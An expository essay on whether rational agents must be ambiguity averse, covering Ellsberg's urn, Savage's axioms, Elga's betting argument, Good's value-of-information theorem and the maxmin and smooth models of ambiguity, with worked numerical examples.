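# Whether Every Rational Agent Would Avoid Ambiguity and Seek Confirmation

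## What the question asks

Most people would rather bet at known odds than at unknown ones. Economists call this ambiguity aversion and have argued since the 1960s over whether it is a mistake. Many people also dislike waiting for news, even news they can do nothing about, and people like to find out that they were right. The broader question is whether any rational agent, whatever its origin, would share these motives, or whether they belong to the particular minds that evolution happened to produce.

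### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked his readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, black and yellow in unknown proportion. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, restate the puzzle with 120 balls. Forty are black. The other eighty are red or yellow, and the person betting has no idea how many there are of each. Someone draws one ball at random, and each bet pays 10 or nothing:

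| Bet on | Black drawn (40 balls) | Red drawn (unknown) | Yellow drawn (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The person chooses between black and red, and then, for the same urn, between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". Ellsberg found that people very often choose black first and "red or yellow" second. Each choice looks sensible on its own. Black wins on exactly 40 balls, while red wins on anywhere from 0 to 80. "Red or yellow" wins on exactly 80, while "black or yellow" wins on anywhere from 40 to 120.

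It is hard to find a belief about the urn that would justify both choices. Suppose a person thinks it holds 20 red balls and 60 yellow. Then black beats red, 40 winning balls to 20, but "black or yellow" also beats "red or yellow", 100 to 80. If she thinks there are 60 red and 20 yellow, "red or yellow" beats "black or yellow", 80 to 60, but red also beats black, 60 to 40. If she thinks there are 40 of each, both pairs tie.

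No other guess about the composition fits her choices either. Let P(b), P(r) and P(y) be her probabilities of black, red and yellow. If she prefers black to red because it is likelier to win, then P(b) > P(r). If she prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" for the same reason, then P(r) + P(y) > P(b) + P(y). Subtracting P(y) from both sides gives P(r) > P(b), which contradicts the first inequality. The contradiction remains even if she is unsure of the composition, because any weighting of the possible compositions averages out to a single distribution, and the proof applies to that distribution. The less common opposite pattern, choosing red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", leads to the same kind of contradiction.

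### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

The standard theory of rational choice is expected utility theory. An agent gives each possible state of the world a probability P and each possible result a utility u, a number for how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act f is the average of the utilities of its results, weighted by probability:

EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

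According to the theory, a rational agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utilities come from her own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff.

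Probabilities can also be derived from preferences. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey a certain list of axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with one definite probability distribution and a utility scale that is fixed apart from its zero and its unit. The urn matters because no such distribution fits Ellsberg's pattern of choices. A dislike of gambling with money doesn't explain the pattern, because each bet has only two possible results. If the utility of winning is set to 1 and the utility of losing to 0, expected utility is just the chance of winning.

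The axiom being challenged is the sure-thing principle, by which a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which both give the same result. If the ball is yellow, bets on black and on red both pay nothing, while bets on "black or yellow" and on "red or yellow" both pay 10. Under the principle, the yellow case can therefore be ignored in both choices. The second choice is then the same as the first, so anyone who prefers black to red must also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

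Ellsberg set out one rationale for the principle. If the person knew that the ball was yellow, she would not care which of the two bets she held. If she knew that it was not yellow, she would want the one that pays on black. Since she has no reason to want the other bet in either case, she should not want it when she doesn't know whether the ball is yellow. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision was accepted so readily. But the yellow column does make some difference, because a bet on red has unknown odds and the same bet with yellow added has known odds. People who reject the principle for cases like the urn start from this difference.

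Ellsberg gathered responses informally, from colleagues and others, and they varied. The economist Paul Samuelson followed the axioms. Some people broke them cheerfully, while the decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to break them and then feel guilty. Savage violated his own principle when Ellsberg tried the choices on him, and on reflection he wanted to keep his choices.

### Risk and ambiguity

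The distinction at work goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated uncertainty that one can measure from uncertainty that one can't. *Risk* is uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities are known, as with a bet on black. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, as with a bet on red. Ellsberg tied ambiguity to the amount and quality of a person's information, and to whether its sources agree, so that there can be a great deal of ambiguity where evidence is plentiful but conflicting. Among his examples outside the urn were the results of research and development and the performance of a new president. (Active inference, a theory of perception and action, has other uses for both words: "risk" for the divergence of expected from preferred outcomes, and "ambiguity" for how unpredictable observations remain, on average, once the hidden state is known.)

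Suppose an agent judges two bets equally likely to win, but one has known odds and the other has unknown odds. She is *ambiguity averse* if she prefers the known odds, *ambiguity neutral* if she is indifferent, and *ambiguity seeking* if she prefers the unknown odds. These definitions require that she judges the bets equally likely. If she bets on black because she suspects that the urn contains few red balls, her choice doesn't reveal her attitude to ambiguity.

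In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured attitudes to ambiguity by changing the share of the known colour, separately for each pair of bets, until a person was indifferent between the two. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn, an ambiguity-neutral person is indifferent at the same share of black balls in both pairs, whatever she believes about red and yellow. An ambiguity-averse person is indifferent between black and red at a lower share of black than between the two-colour bets. When the share of black is between those two points, she makes Ellsberg's pair of choices.

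### Entropy and surprisal

Dislike of not knowing is a vaguer motive than ambiguity aversion, but two quantities from information theory make part of it precise. The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Heads and tails on a fair coin each have a surprisal of −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.3 bits.

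Surprisal is a number and doesn't have to come with any feeling. Every sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 20 bits, but people aren't surprised to see one. Surprisal depends on the model as well as the event, so if someone wrongly believes the bent coin is fair, tails has a surprisal of 1 bit for them.

*Entropy* is the average surprisal expected before looking. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The bent coin is easier to predict, so its entropy is lower, at about 0.47 bits (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3).

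One option can be more ambiguous than another without having more entropy. For example, a trick coin might have either two heads or two tails. A person with no reason to favour either possibility gives heads a probability of one half, so the next toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. An agent who cared only about the entropy of that toss would be indifferent between the coins, while an ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on the fair one. Over ten tosses, the fair coin has an entropy of 10 bits, but the trick coin still has only 1, because the first toss reveals the results of the other nine. An agent who wanted to minimise entropy over all ten tosses would therefore choose the trick coin, despite its unknown odds.

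### Validation

The wish to have one's beliefs confirmed covers three different things, all of which people call validation. One is *evidence that supports one's model*. Suppose a driver who believes she knows the quickest way to work predicts one morning that the drive will take twenty minutes, and it does. She did nothing to bring about that result except drive, and her prediction could have been wrong. This sense of validation connects most directly with surprisal, because an observation has low surprisal when her model gave it a high probability.

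Now suppose she times her route only on Sundays, when the roads are empty, because she expects it to do well then. These are *tests chosen because they are expected to confirm*. She will get good times but learn little from them, since almost any route would do well on a Sunday.

Or she describes her route to a colleague, who says she is clever to have found it. This is *approval from others*. It may give her some evidence about the route if the colleague has driven the alternatives, but often it gives her none, and she may enjoy it just as much.

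An agent could want any of these without the others. A scientist may hope her theory is true and still design the experiment most likely to refute it. An argument that rational agents seek supporting evidence would not show that they seek easy tests, let alone praise.

### Wanting something for itself

A motive is *intrinsic* if an agent wants something for its own sake, and *instrumental* if she wants it as a means to something else. The driver wants to know the quickest route so that she can leave home later. If she moved to another city and still wanted to know, her curiosity would be at least partly intrinsic.

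Either kind of motive can produce the same behaviour, and the urn shows how easily the two are confused. So8res, a writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who offer bets usually expect to win them. Suppose someone faces the two pairs of bets with two separate urns and suspects that an opponent has filled both. She expects few red balls in the first urn, so she bets on black. She expects few yellow balls in the second, so she avoids "black or yellow". She has made Ellsberg's two choices using ordinary probabilities, with a different distribution for each urn, and she avoids the unknown odds because she expects to lose, not because she dislikes ambiguity. The remaining dispute is about someone who has no such suspicion and would still pay something for the known odds.

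### What "every rational agent" may mean

In decision theory, a rational agent is usually one whose preferences satisfy given axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a minimal account of rationality, since it leaves open which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Under this definition, whether ambiguity aversion is rational depends on which axioms are chosen. Ellsberg's choices are irrational if the axioms include the sure-thing principle, but may be rational if they don't. The definition therefore can't settle the question without a reason to accept the axioms.

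Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational for someone if she does not regret it after seeing it analyzed. People who judge an event less likely than one of its own special cases tend to be embarrassed once they see the error, but many of Ellsberg's subjects were not embarrassed by their choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that the analysis should also include what such preferences lead to when new information arrives and the person has to choose again.

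On another reading, a rational agent is one that pursues its goals effectively, whatever they are, and axioms matter only to the extent that breaking them makes the agent less effective. The usual example of a harmful violation is someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She trades A for B and B for C, then pays a little to trade C for A, and ends up where she began with less money. It is less obvious that ambiguity aversion causes a comparable loss.

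Both readings leave out the time and computation that thinking takes. No actual agent can list every state of the world and average over all of them, so we could instead call an agent rational if it *does as well as its limited computation allows*. A crude rule such as "stay away from odds you can't work out" might then be rational for an agent with little time and computing power, but pointless for one with more of both.

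On the widest reading, a rational agent is anything that *persists*, meaning that it keeps itself going as something distinct from its surroundings. This includes bacteria, though most philosophers would not call a bacterium rational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "agent" for things capable of deliberation. A result about everything that persists would apply to rational and foolish agents alike, so it could not show that a motive is part of being rational.

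Whichever reading one adopts, what rationality *requires* differs from what it *permits*. A rational person may prefer tea to coffee, but she doesn't have to. The claim that every rational agent would avoid ambiguity is about what rationality requires, so a single rational agent who is indifferent to ambiguity would refute it. The claim that a rational agent could avoid ambiguity is much weaker, and refuting it requires showing that every agent who avoids ambiguity is irrational.

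The philosophical literature often debates the weaker claim that an attitude is rationally permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), for instance, presents the case that certain kinds of risk aversion are permissible in this sense. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe the economists they criticise as treating the attitude to ambiguity as a matter of taste. If that description is right, even those who defend ambiguity aversion as rational do not hold that every rational agent would have it, since rational agents can differ in their tastes.

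The question has four competing answers. Bayesians hold that a rational agent maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution and values reducing uncertainty only as a means to something else. Defenders of ambiguity aversion hold that an agent with too little information to settle on one distribution may reasonably avoid unknown odds, for example by judging each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions (maxmin expected utility). According to the free energy principle, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising an upper bound on surprisal. Its proponents derive the avoidance of surprise from what it takes to persist. Others regard all these motives as products of evolution or limited computation, so an agent with a different history or more computing power might well lack them.

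## The Bayesian view that uncertainty matters only as a means

A Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution, which she updates by Bayes' rule, and she is neutral to ambiguity. She may still work hard to gather information, but only because it helps her make better choices.

### What Savage's theorem shows

Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities from how she ranks acts. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Leaving an umbrella at home, for instance, assigns "wet" to the state where it rains and "dry" to the state where it doesn't.

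Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if a fair 100-ticket lottery draws one of her 37 tickets. Her probability of rain is then 0.37. Savage's axioms guarantee that numbers found this way add up as probabilities should.

For people who make Ellsberg's choices, the values of separate bets don't add up to the value of the combined bet. Suppose an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. An ambiguity-averse person might value a bet on red like 35 tickets in a 120-ticket lottery, and a bet on yellow the same way, for a total of 70, but value a bet on "red or yellow" like 80 tickets, since exactly 80 balls win. A Bayesian who treats red and yellow alike has to value each like 40 tickets, the same as black.

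Only her chance of winning matters in these bets. If she gives equal weight to every possible number of red balls from 0 to 80, the average is 40, and her chance of winning on red is 1/3. Red is a better bet than black in some possible urns and a worse one in others, but the differences cancel exactly, so she would pay nothing to swap red for black.

A coin toss makes the case stronger. Suppose she tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the urn holds r red balls, her chance of winning is ½ · r/120 + ½ · (80 − r)/120 = 1/3, whatever r is. She now has the same known odds as a bet on black, without paying for them. Once the coin lands, she has an ordinary bet on red or on yellow, and it seems strange that she should now pay to get out of it. A defender of ambiguity aversion can answer that the coin toss was a hedge, which is gone once she knows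 the result.

A theorem that assumes the sure-thing principle won't persuade people who reject that principle, so the Bayesian needs an argument from premises they accept.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga tries to provide one. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers think that evidence like this doesn't support any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and that a rational person's probability should be a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga disagrees. He allows two rational people to have different probabilities on the same evidence, but thinks each of them must have an exact one.

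Let H be some proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers the agent two bets, one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The agent knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money, valuing every dollar equally. If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whether or not H is true. If she refuses both, she gets nothing. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would take at least one of the bets.

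An agent with an exact probability p always accepts at least one of the two bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every p meets at least one of these conditions. But if her probability is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from 12.5 down to −5, and that of B from −7.5 up to 10. Many of the decision rules proposed for such agents treat each bet as optional, so she may refuse both and give up the $5 she would be sure to gain by taking both.

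A defender of ranges could propose a stricter rule, such as betting according to the midpoint, here 45%. But then she should pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true, and Elga points out that this price is as precise as the probability that the evidence was supposedly too thin to support. Another option is to say that refusing A narrows her range to between 60% and 80%, so she then accepts B, but by the same logic, putting on a rain poncho would make her more confident that it will rain.

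She might instead plan to accept B if she refuses A, or treat refusing both as an irrational sequence. Elga argues against these proposals by imagining Sally, who is offered B on its own in one case and after refusing A in another. Accepting B affects her money in the same way in both cases, and she cares only about money, so he argues that refusing B can't be rational in one case and irrational in the other.

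The main reply to Elga is that an ambiguity-averse agent can look ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the case of an agent who follows maxmin expected utility, judging each act by its lowest expected utility over her range. When B arrives, she has already decided about A, and her lowest expected utilities are:

| | Accept B | Refuse B |
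|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing A | −7.5 | 0 |

She will accept B if she has accepted A and refuse it if she has refused A. Since she can work this out before she decides about A, her real choice is between a certain $5 and nothing, and she takes both bets. But she would refuse either bet if it were offered alone, which no agent with an exact probability would do. She therefore treats unknown odds differently from a Bayesian without giving up the sure gain. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument fails against this rule.

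Mahtani herself doesn't think the reply works. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities typically waver. Someone who is unsure whether to pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains in London on a distant date may accept on a whim, and could just as easily have refused. Such a person can't predict their own later choice, so they can't use it to decide about A. This is a good objection to the reply as an account of ordinary people, but it is weaker against the claim that some rational agent could be ambiguity averse, because an agent that reliably follows the maxmin rule can predict its own choices. It would also behave differently from an agent with an exact probability. With a range from 0.1 to 0.8, it would pay at most 10 cents for the ticket but charge at least 80 cents to sell one.

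Other critics question Elga's premise. Chandler objects in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga gives no independent support for it, and shows that at least one rule for imprecise agents satisfies a slightly weaker version. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also find his assumptions about sequences of choices too strong. The premise is plausible, since refusing both bets leaves the agent worse off than accepting both, whatever happens. But it counts only against rules that allow her to refuse both, and the maxmin rule, used with foresight, does not allow this. Elga's remaining objection is that the maxmin rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

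### Good's theorem

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether, of two equal probabilities, we should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing". Torsell traces several answers to it. In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson used the example of a card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13 if we know only that it came from a full pack, but 1/5 if we notice a mark on its back and know that one in five of the marked cards is a court card. Both figures are right given the information behind them, so why should we prefer the second?

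The best-known answer is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Savage had already proved a version in 1954, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey proved another in a note from the 1920s, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). According to the theorem, if an agent can look at evidence for free before she chooses, her expected utility is at least as high as if she chooses without looking.

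The proof is short. Suppose she will choose one act a from a fixed list, its utility u(a, h) depends on which hypothesis h is true, and a test will give some result e. For each act and each result, let

f(a, e) = Σ P(h) · P(e | h) · u(a, h), summed over the hypotheses h.

This is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is e. Adding up f(a, e) over all the results gives the act's whole expected utility. Without the test, she has to pick one act for every case, so the best she can do is the largest of these totals:

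max over a of Σ f(a, e), summed over the results e.

With the test, she can pick an act after seeing the result. By Bayes' rule, the best act after e is the one with the largest f(a, e), so her expected utility is

Σ [max over a of f(a, e)], summed over the results e.

Let a* be the act she would have picked without the test. For each result, the largest f(a, e) is at least f(a*, e). Adding these up shows that the second quantity is at least as large as the first. She can always ignore the result and do a*, so looking can't make her worse off in expectation.

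For example, suppose a bet wins 10 if some event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't, and she gives the event a probability of 0.4. Without any test, accepting has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so she declines and gets 0. Now suppose she can take a free test that is 80% accurate, whether or not the event happens. The test is positive with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the rest follows from Bayes' rule:

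| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of the event afterwards | Expected gain if she bets | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.44 | 0.73 | 4.55 | bet |
| Negative | 0.56 | 0.14 | −7.14 | decline |

She bets only after a positive result, so her expected gain with the test is 0.44 × 4.55 = 2.0. If utility is linear in money, she should be willing to pay up to 2.0 for it. A perfect test would be worth 4.0, since she would bet and win in the 40% of cases where the event happens.

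### When information is worth nothing

The two quantities in the theorem are equal when the same act is best whatever the result. The information then has no value, however much uncertainty it removes.

Suppose the bet still wins 10 but loses only 1. She would now accept it without the test, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. After a negative result, the event still has a probability of 1/7, and the bet has an expected value of 10/7 − 6/7, or about 0.57. She therefore accepts whatever the test shows, so the test is worth 0 to her, whereas it was worth 2.0 with the earlier bet. Yet on average it reduces her entropy by the same amount in both cases, from about 0.97 bits to 0.70.

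This is why Good's theorem doesn't support a general dislike of uncertainty. On this account, a person has no reason to want news sooner if she can do nothing about it.

The theorem implies that she can even prefer unknown odds. Suppose the earlier trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and she may watch one toss before betting 10 on either side for the next. The first toss shows her which coin it is, so she is certain to win. With a fair coin, watching a toss doesn't help, and her expected gain is 0. She therefore prefers the coin with unknown odds, because she can learn something useful about it. If she had to bet before any toss, she would be indifferent between the two.

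### The conditions of the theorem

The information must take no money or effort to get. A test worth 2.0 isn't worth taking if it costs 3.0. Looking also mustn't change what the agent is trying to find out. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a joke from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is dry.

The agent must have a single prior distribution and expect to update it by Bayes' rule, then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that her captor is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her update on the opposite of whatever she observes. She would do better not to look. So would someone who expects to draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then deliberately pick the worst act.

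Nobody else may react to, or predict, her decision to look. A card player may lose by peeking at an opponent's hand if the opponent sees her do it and changes his play. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a case with a reliable predictor, where the agent can look out of the window before choosing between a black box and a white one. If the predictor expected her to look, there is $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If not, there is $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box. By her present probabilities, that has an expected payoff of 50 cents, so she should not look.

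Schwarz's calculation uses *causal* decision theory, which values acts by what they bring about. Skyrms notes that Good's theorem also fails in *evidential* decision theory, which values acts by what they indicate. An evidential agent may turn down free evidence because taking it would indicate bad news.

Finally, the agent must not like or dislike knowing something for its own sake. Schwarz gives the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys the suspense. A summary that names the villain would spoil the suspense and make her prefer the biography, so she does better to choose without reading the summary.

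This last condition also limits what the Bayesian view can rule out. Savage's outcomes may include anything the agent cares about, such as suspense, curiosity or the discomfort of not knowing. An agent can therefore be coherent and want knowledge for its own sake, but the theory doesn't require her to want it. An equally rational agent could be incurious about anything that won't affect her choices.

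### Knowledge as a means to almost any goal

Good's proof doesn't restrict what the utilities are for, so it applies to an agent with any goal, as long as the other conditions hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument about advanced artificial agents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He observes that some things, which he calls *convergent instrumental values*, are useful for achieving almost any final goal. He argues that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to want better reasoning and many kinds of information. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating digits of pi. An agent that counts sand would benefit from knowing where the beaches are, and one that calculates pi would benefit from knowing how to build faster computers, though neither needs to find its subject interesting.

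The argument is convincing for agents that face many decisions about a world they don't know well. But Good's theorem guarantees only that free information won't reduce expected utility. Information is worth seeking only if it could change what the agent does and is worth what the agent gives up to get it. Bostrom accepts both limits. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may also need little knowledge of its own, and one whose goals include staying ignorant of something has a reason to avoid learning it. Ignorance can also be useful in bargaining if others can see what an agent knows. Bostrom's conclusion is about what many intelligent agents are likely to want in a wide range of situations, so it allows for rational agents that want to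 know very little.

He applies the same reasoning to coherence. An agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability theory will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, if someone clever enough offers them. But an agent that doesn't expect such offers, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose, and it saves the effort of making all its beliefs consistent. By the same reasoning, if rationality means pursuing one's goals effectively, an agent that would refuse both of Elga's bets has a costly flaw only if it is likely to face offers like them.

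## The view that avoiding ambiguity is rational

Defenders of ambiguity aversion start from an agent with too little evidence to settle on a single probability distribution. They need a further argument to show that she should prefer known odds, because she could instead favor unknown odds or choose at random.

### Keeping the choices after reflection

Ellsberg's case rests partly on his claim that many thoughtful people, including Savage, want to keep their choices even after they see the conflict with the sure-thing principle. If that is right, the choices are probably not careless mistakes. They could still be wrong, since people can stand by an error after thinking about it.

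Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, give reflection a larger role. They treat a theory of rationality as a model of how people would like to behave. Someone who wants to be consistent may still give in to temptation, and the lapse doesn't count against consistency as an ideal. But people also want to avoid acting on made-up numbers, and this wish can conflict with the sure-thing principle.

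### When the evidence doesn't support a number

Their example is a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who sees the poster has no idea whether the words refer to enzymes, grammatical structures or mathematical groups. A Bayesian must still assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. She could choose one half, dividing her belief equally between the claim being true and its being false. She could also divide it equally among four cases: all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, nothing is both, or the two classes merely overlap. The probability would then be one quarter. She has no evidence that favours either way of dividing her belief.

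Savage's axioms don't help an agent choose her probabilities, because they only require them to be consistent with each other. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can update by Bayes' rule forever without changing her mind or violating an axiom. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that rational beliefs must fit both the evidence and each other, and that it is irrational to act as if one had good reasons for a belief when one doesn't.

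The problem matters more when the stakes are high. Suppose a government suspects another country will have nuclear weapons within a year, but its experts disagree about how likely this is. If the government assumes a probability of 90%, going to war may have the highest expected utility, but if it assumes 20%, war may not. Gilboa and colleagues argue that a government can hardly justify a war with a number it picked to satisfy some axioms.

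They describe two ways out. The government could keep the peace by default unless it has good reason not to, which means giving up *completeness*, the axiom that an agent can rank any two acts. Or it could compare the worst cases, which means giving up the sure-thing principle. They admit that both have drawbacks, since defaults protect whatever happens to be the status quo and the sure-thing principle is attractive. In their view, some situations have no perfectly rational choice, and we can ask only whether one choice is more rational than another.

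They also question how widely the sure-thing principle applies. Another of Ellsberg's examples has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Whichever colour they bet on, many people prefer to draw from the known urn. To show that this preference violates the principle, we have to define states that specify a draw from both urns and consider the event that the two balls have different colours. But the person draws from only one urn, so she will never find out whether this event happened. The argument also requires her to have preferences over 16 conceivable acts, when only four are on offer.

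Many real decisions are like this. Someone who opens a business in one industry never learns how she would have done in another. This is a good reason to trust the axioms less when the states are so artificial, but it doesn't apply to the single urn, where anyone can check whether the ball drawn is yellow.

### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility. If C is the agent's set of probability distributions, the value of an act f is its lowest expected utility over the set:

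V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

Suppose she faces the urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, each bet pays 10 or nothing, and utility equals the payoff. The third column below gives the value of each bet if C includes every possible composition. The last column gives the values for a less cautious agent who considers only compositions with 30 to 50 red balls.

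| Bet on | Fewest winning balls | Value, any composition | Value, 30 to 50 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 40 | 10/3 | 3.33 |
| red | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| black or yellow | 40 | 10/3 | 5.83 |
| red or yellow | 80 | 20/3 | 6.67 |

Both agents prefer black to red and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", as Ellsberg's subjects did. They don't contradict themselves, because the urn's worst composition depends on the bet. The worst urn for a bet on red has as few red balls as possible, and the worst for a bet on "black or yellow" has as few yellow balls as possible.

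The rule is less pessimistic than an older one by the statistician Abraham Wald, under which an agent considers only the worst outcome of each bet. Every bet on the urn can lose, so an agent using Wald's rule would value all four at 0.

The smaller set could come from a best guess that the agent doesn't fully trust. The survey *Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) describes a method that mixes a best guess with the whole range of possibilities. If she puts three quarters of the weight on 40 red balls and one quarter on "anything from 0 to 80", her range is 30 to 50.

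### The axioms behind the rule

Four of Gilboa and Schmeidler's six axioms are fairly ordinary. They require that the agent ranks all acts consistently, that small changes in probability don't cause jumps in her ranking, that she prefers an act that is better in every state, and that she isn't indifferent between all acts. The other two concern *mixtures*, in which the state is settled and then a chance device decides which of two acts pays out. In an even mixture of bets on red and yellow, for example, someone draws the ball and then tosses a coin to decide which bet counts.

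Under the usual theory's independence axiom, an agent who prefers f to g must still prefer f after both are mixed with a third act h in the same proportion. The urn shows why the maxmin agent rejects this axiom. She values a bet on black at 10/3 and a bet on red at 0, so she prefers black. If each bet is mixed evenly with a bet on yellow, the mixture of black and yellow is worth only 5/3 to her, because there may be no yellow balls. The mixture of red and yellow is worth 10/3, because each of the 80 red and yellow balls gives her a half chance of winning, however many there are of each color. Her preference reverses because yellow hedges a bet on red but not a bet on black.

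Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h gives the same result in every state, so that it can't act as a hedge. They call this *certainty-independence*. If she mixes each of the original bets evenly with a sure payment of 4, the mixture with black is worth 11/3 and the other is worth 2, so black is still better.

Their remaining axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, requires an agent who is indifferent between two acts to find any mixture of them at least as good as either one. For example, an agent who considers every composition values red and yellow at 0 each, but values their even mixture at 10/3.

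In the coin argument for the Bayesian view, the agent tosses her coin first and then bets on the colour it selects. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, point out that this order provides no hedge, because she always ends up holding an ambiguous bet. If the coin is tossed after the draw, it evens out her prospects on red and yellow balls. This supports the defender who says that her hedge is gone once she knows how the coin landed.

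Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when she can be represented as maximising the lowest expected utility over some non-empty set of distributions. The set must be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every average of its members. Her preferences determine the set uniquely.

The theorem does not require the set to fit the evidence. Etner and colleagues stress that the set is as subjective as Savage's single distribution, so an agent could satisfy every axiom while insisting for no reason that the urn holds between 70 and 75 red balls. Even a sensible range brings back the problem of arbitrariness, because it is hard to say why it should be 30 to 50 rather than 29 to 51. A defender can answer that including every composition isn't arbitrary. But an agent who did the same for cydophines would have a range from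 0 to 1, and the rule would then rank acts only by their worst outcomes, as Wald's does.

An insurance example adapted from Etner and colleagues shows how this kind of caution differs from having no preference. Someone with 150 may lose 50, and she thinks the chance of this is between one third and one half. Without insurance, her expected wealth is between 125 and about 133. If full cover costs 20, she is sure to have 130. Buying it therefore gives her higher expected wealth under some of her distributions and lower under others. Under the economist Truman Bewley's rule, she prefers one act to another only if it is better under all her distributions, so she has no preference. Under the maxmin rule she buys, and would at any price below 25.

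### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that doesn't focus entirely on the worst case. The agent considers several hypotheses θ about the true probabilities and gives each a weight μ(θ). She calculates the act's expected utility under each hypothesis, applies an increasing function φ to the result, and then takes the average:

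V(f) = Σ μ(θ) · φ(Σ P(s | θ) · u(f(s))), with the outer sum over hypotheses and the inner one over states.

Suppose an urn is either all red or all black, with equal chance, and a bet on red pays 100. Let φ be the square root and let utility equal money. The bet has an expected utility of 100 if the urn is all red and 0 if it is all black, so its value is ½ · √100 + ½ · √0 = 5. If the urn is known to be half red, the bet has an expected utility of 50 and a value of √50, or about 7.07. The agent therefore prefers to bet on the known urn, although she thinks red is equally likely in both. Betting on the unknown urn is worth as much to her as a known 25% chance of winning 100, since √25 = 5.

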